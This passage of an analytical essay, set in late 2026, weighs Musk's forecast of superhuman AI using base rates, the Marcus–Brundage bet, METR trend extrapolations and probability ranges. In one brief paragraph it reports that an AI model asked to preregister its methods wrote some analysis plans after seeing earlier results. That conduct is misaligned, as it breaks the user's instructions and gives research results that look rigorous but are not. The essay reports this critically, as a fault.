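3. Separate evidence already in hand from extrapolation. A model's past score won't change, but a trend can stop.
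4. Ask what the cited benchmark leaves out, and what harness and budget produced the score. Good criteria specify this in advance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's Pokémon task allows "no special fine-tuning and only a generic scaffold".
5. Extrapolate with at least two rates of progress. If the forecast comes true only at the faster rate, it depends on a guess that the faster rate will last.
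6. Start from a base rate, the share of similar predictions that came true, and adjust it for the evidence. Without one, a vivid argument can seem stronger than it is.
7. Consider the speaker's record and interests. This step comes late because someone with a poor record and shares to sell may still have a good argument.
8. State a probability and a date for checking it. Otherwise nobody can score the assessment either.

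### Base rates from past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Predictions often differed by 50 years, so many had to be badly wrong. Just over a third placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they followed much the same pattern as the rest.

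A spreadsheet mistake also produced the study's well-known finding that experts' predictions looked just like other people's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. The study had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

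Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field:

| Group | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest. The table can't show whether they knew more or were just more hopeful, because none of the predicted dates had yet proved right.

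Such forecasts could still come true despite the 15 failures. Every forecast that expires before human-level AI exists must fail, so the success rate stays at zero until the first success, however close that is. Most of the predictions also looked decades ahead, while Musk's first deadline was 11 months away. The study is better evidence for wide uncertainty than for any particular probability. AI Impacts adds that strong disagreement among predictions means many of them are wrong, but the set as a whole can still be informative.

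The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, provides a base rate for forecasts over a much shorter period. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its authors grade a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly correct prediction counts as half. The latest ten did worse, with two hits, five partly right and three misses.

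Many of the failed predictions were too early. In 2023, for example, the State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The 2024 edition marked this as a miss, but developers soon spent that much. With half credit for partly correct predictions, those made up to 2024 scored 63% on research and 38% on investment.

The 48% can't be applied directly to Musk's forecast either. The authors predict specific events, such as a company passing a sales threshold, and many of these are unlikely enough that the 48% shouldn't be compared with a coin flip. Musk's forecast requires AI to outdo people in every field at once. If AI had a 90% chance of outdoing people in each of ten independent fields, its chance of doing so in all ten would be only 35%. Real fields aren't independent, but AI is still less likely to succeed in all of them than in any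 one. The authors also grade their own predictions, so the true rate may be somewhat lower.

A base rate gives a starting probability, but people tend to be too sure of their estimates. Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% intervals. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have answered "0 to 100", but many gave intervals so narrow that they did not overlap. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found that at most half of the intervals could be right whatever the result, so he could tell that his readers were overconfident before the outcome was known.

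Carlini saw the same pattern on the other questions, among both readers who expected AGI soon and those who thought language models would never be useful. The people who answered AI Digest's survey about 2025 were much better calibrated.

### A bet that makes "AGI" checkable

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet about the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks at three levels of difficulty:

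- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language.
- The most capable people: write Pulitzer-level books, write Oscar-level screenplays, make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

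Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; if Brundage loses, he would give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage should expect to gain only if he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of succeeding. However, both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet only determines who picks the charities. Marcus also warned readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

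The Metaculus question on weak AGI can stay open just because nobody bothers to demonstrate a qualifying system. The bet's judging rules avoid this problem. A panel of judges accepted by both men decides whether each task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a task can count even if no company has tried it. The system may be adapted to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not win the bet. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide.

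Marcus and Brundage still had to clarify two tasks. They specified that the biographies and obituaries should match the New York Times's in length and quality. For the mathematical task, AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, which may rely only on results that formal libraries already contain or that need little extra reading. "Pulitzer-level" remains a matter of taste, so the panel will have to judge it.

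Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote in September that AI had completed "approximately zero" of the ten tasks, although in July he had allowed for as many as two. He has a stake in the answer, and later results make some of the tasks hard to dismiss:

- Converting proofs: GPT-6 Astra translated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours, which is strong evidence of the skill. But AI had also written that proof, and the bet is about papers by other people.
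- Scientific discovery: The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are historic results, but the task requires "little or no human involvement". In November's mathematical work, people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The judges would also have to accept a proof as a scientific discovery.
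- Video games: Astra's 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 comes close to what the task describes. But those games are simple and turn-based, and the bet covers almost any game.

The books and screenplays look furthest away. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that AI was "remarkably bad" at writing. If the judges reject both, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks, and the bet could depend on how much credit AI deserves for the mathematical proofs.

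The bet is stricter than the expert reading of AGI. An AI that matched most professionals but not the most capable people could do only the first six tasks, and Brundage would lose.

### Applying the first steps to Musk's forecast

Musk made two forecasts in one answer. For 2026 he said only "might", so no outcome could prove him wrong. His other forecast, "no later than next year", is firm and expires at the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* records that in 2025 he defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". His forecast therefore belongs to the smarter-than-anyone reading, but other people will use it to argue about AGI in the weaker senses, so it is useful to write criteria for all three readings.

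| Reading | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| Task | One AI system equals human experts on at least eight of ten benchmarks with checkable answers, which supporters and critics choose together |
| Expert | Judges who don't know who did the work rate one system at least as highly as a typical professional on most of a random sample of computer-based tasks from 20 occupations, including projects lasting weeks |
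| Smarter than anyone | Judges in each of 20 intellectual fields agree that one system outdoes the best living person |

All three criteria leave out physical work, which seems the fairest interpretation of "smarter".

In January, Musk was extrapolating from a pace of progress he described as exponential, according to the World Economic Forum. By December there was much more evidence, including solutions to two Millennium Prize Problems. On 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof as evidence that machines were becoming smarter than the best human experts. He saw the main remaining obstacles as specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments.

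Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that AI still could not drive in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes readers who answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's examples count against "smarter than any human at anything" but not against a claim limited to intellectual work. The Riemann proof covers only one intellectual field.

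The proofs also came from unusually favourable conditions. OpenAI could afford to run thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes, and Lean could check the result, whereas there is no equivalent tool for checking a company's marketing plan.

Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 on this less tidy kind of work. In One Useful Thing, he judged it "almost" AGI by his version of the expert reading. He asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. He would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had presented the plan at the end of a semester. He stopped before launch, partly because the service relied on infrastructure that did not yet exist, so he did not find out whether Fable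 could run the business.

Mollick also asked Fable for an original research paper. Fable studied how company registrations changed when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1 and when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable had also written some of its analysis plans after seeing earlier results, although Mollick had asked it to register its methods in advance. These are serious faults in research, and a benchmark that scores only final answers would miss them.

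Other users found similar weaknesses in a rival model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

### Whether checkable and open-ended tasks are drifting apart

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that such weaknesses are part of a wider pattern, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. Most benchmarks use automatic scoring, and the tasks a program can score are also the easiest for companies to train models on with reinforcement learning. Benchmarks therefore mainly measure the work that training improves most. If that progress doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks, forecasts based on benchmarks will give dates that are too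 early.

Their own evidence comes from CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks. Leading agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" them. But human researchers' papers are often rejected too, so it would help to know how people would have done on the same assignment. A single round of tests also can't show that the gap is growing. Naam's data on OpenAI's staff supports that claim better, because it shows AI improving much more slowly on real work than METR's trend implied.

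Reliability varies in a similar way even within programming. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research forecast that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It put the 90% horizon for the same tasks at only hours or days. Users who can easily check the results can discard the failures and benefit from the longer horizon, but the shorter one matters more when checking is hard.

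The most convincing reply is that developers can turn open-ended work into training data too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) writes that a company can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train the next model on the recordings. theahura has not yet heard a reason why AI could not learn a given human skill this way, and thinks sceptics should now have to give one.

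AI also shows signs of improving at open-ended work. In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik describes asking a chatbot to advise the US president on a shortage of home care workers. It wrote a technical memo on federal grants, Medicaid pay and visas for carers, estimated the costs, and added a political strategy he had not requested. Rodrik had long believed that imagination would remain a human task, and he reluctantly gave up that belief. He did not compare the memo with one by a human adviser, but he is well qualified to judge it.

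theahura's argument is a good reason to doubt that the gap is permanent. It's less helpful for predicting when the gap will close. A recording shows what someone did but not whether it was wise, and a project that lasts a year provides only one example. Both sides could also be right for a while, because the gap widens whenever AI improves faster on checkable tasks, even if it is getting better at everything. For a deadline at the end of 2026, the argument comes too late, since recordings made now can only help later models. It carries more weight for 2027.

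### Trends, the speaker's record and the probabilities

The table extrapolates roughly from METR's 80% time horizon, which had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by April 2026. It applies doubling times of seven months (the long-run rate), four months, and three months (close to the fastest rate METR has estimated).

| Doubling time | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | 22 hours |
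| 4 months | 12 hours | 99 hours, or about 2.5 working weeks |
| 3 months | 20 hours | 315 hours, or nearly 2 working months |

At any of these rates, AI would not reach an 80% chance of finishing a week-long software project by the end of 2026, but at the two faster rates it would by the end of 2027. The best people in many fields work on a single project for years, so even the fastest rate falls well short of Musk's standard. The calculation could underestimate AI if progress speeds up again, or overestimate it on work that is harder to check than METR's tasks.

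Metaculus forecasts provide a base rate closer to Musk's claim. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026 forecasters there gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029. If the chance is the same each year, that is roughly 7% to 9% a year, depending on whether "by 2029" means the start or the end of that year. AI's rapid progress since February is a reason to raise that estimate, though Musk predicted something harder than AGI, which is a reason to lower it. Cotra gave 5% to nearly the same claim about 2026.

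Musk's earlier deadlines, in mid-2025 and at the end of 2025, both passed without AI meeting his standard. On 31 August 2026, he wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Three weeks later, according to Mehta (2026) in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, he extended this to the end of 2027 or 2028 for all fields. In the 29 months between April 2024 and September 2026, his expected date moved 24 to 36 months later, so on average it came no closer.

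His announcement in November that superintelligence had arrived seems to contradict those dates. Soon afterwards he was again writing in the future tense. AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* quotes him as writing that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields". The two statements are compatible if he thinks superintelligence exists but cannot yet do everything. But then its arrival does not fulfil his January forecast under his own definition.

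Musk profits when investors expect rapid progress in AI, and Marcus argues that Musk's missed forecasts nearly always err in the direction that helps his companies' share prices. Marcus has his own reputation as a sceptic to protect. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a non-expert's forecast by imagining that someone else had made it. If an unknown engineer had predicted AI smarter than any human within 11 months because progress was exponential, the argument would have convinced few people.

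With less than four weeks of 2026 left, these ranges seem reasonable:

| Reading | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 90–97% | 95–99% |
| Expert | 5–15% | 30–55% |
| Smarter than anyone | Under 1% | 5–15% |

If the claim is read as being about tasks, most of the remaining doubt is about which ten benchmarks the two sides would choose. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, so some tests with checkable answers are still difficult.

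The expert reading is much less certain. Mollick's "almost" makes it hard to justify a probability below 5% for 2026, but the faults he found are common enough to keep it low. For 2027, *AI 2027* gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which is a higher standard than the expert reading. The Metaculus forecast and the CRUX results point to a lower figure. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* in November that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. A wide range of 30% to 55% reflects that disagreement.

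As Musk himself interprets the claim, AI would have to surpass the best living person in every intellectual field by the end of this year, including fields such as fiction where it is still weak. This could happen by the end of 2027 if AI takes over much of its own development, but progress would probably have to speed up a good deal more.

The judges should count only systems that exist by 31 December and should have until 31 March to test them, since companies may release models in the last days of the year. The first check is therefore due on 31 March 2027, and the check on Musk's firm forecast is due a year later.
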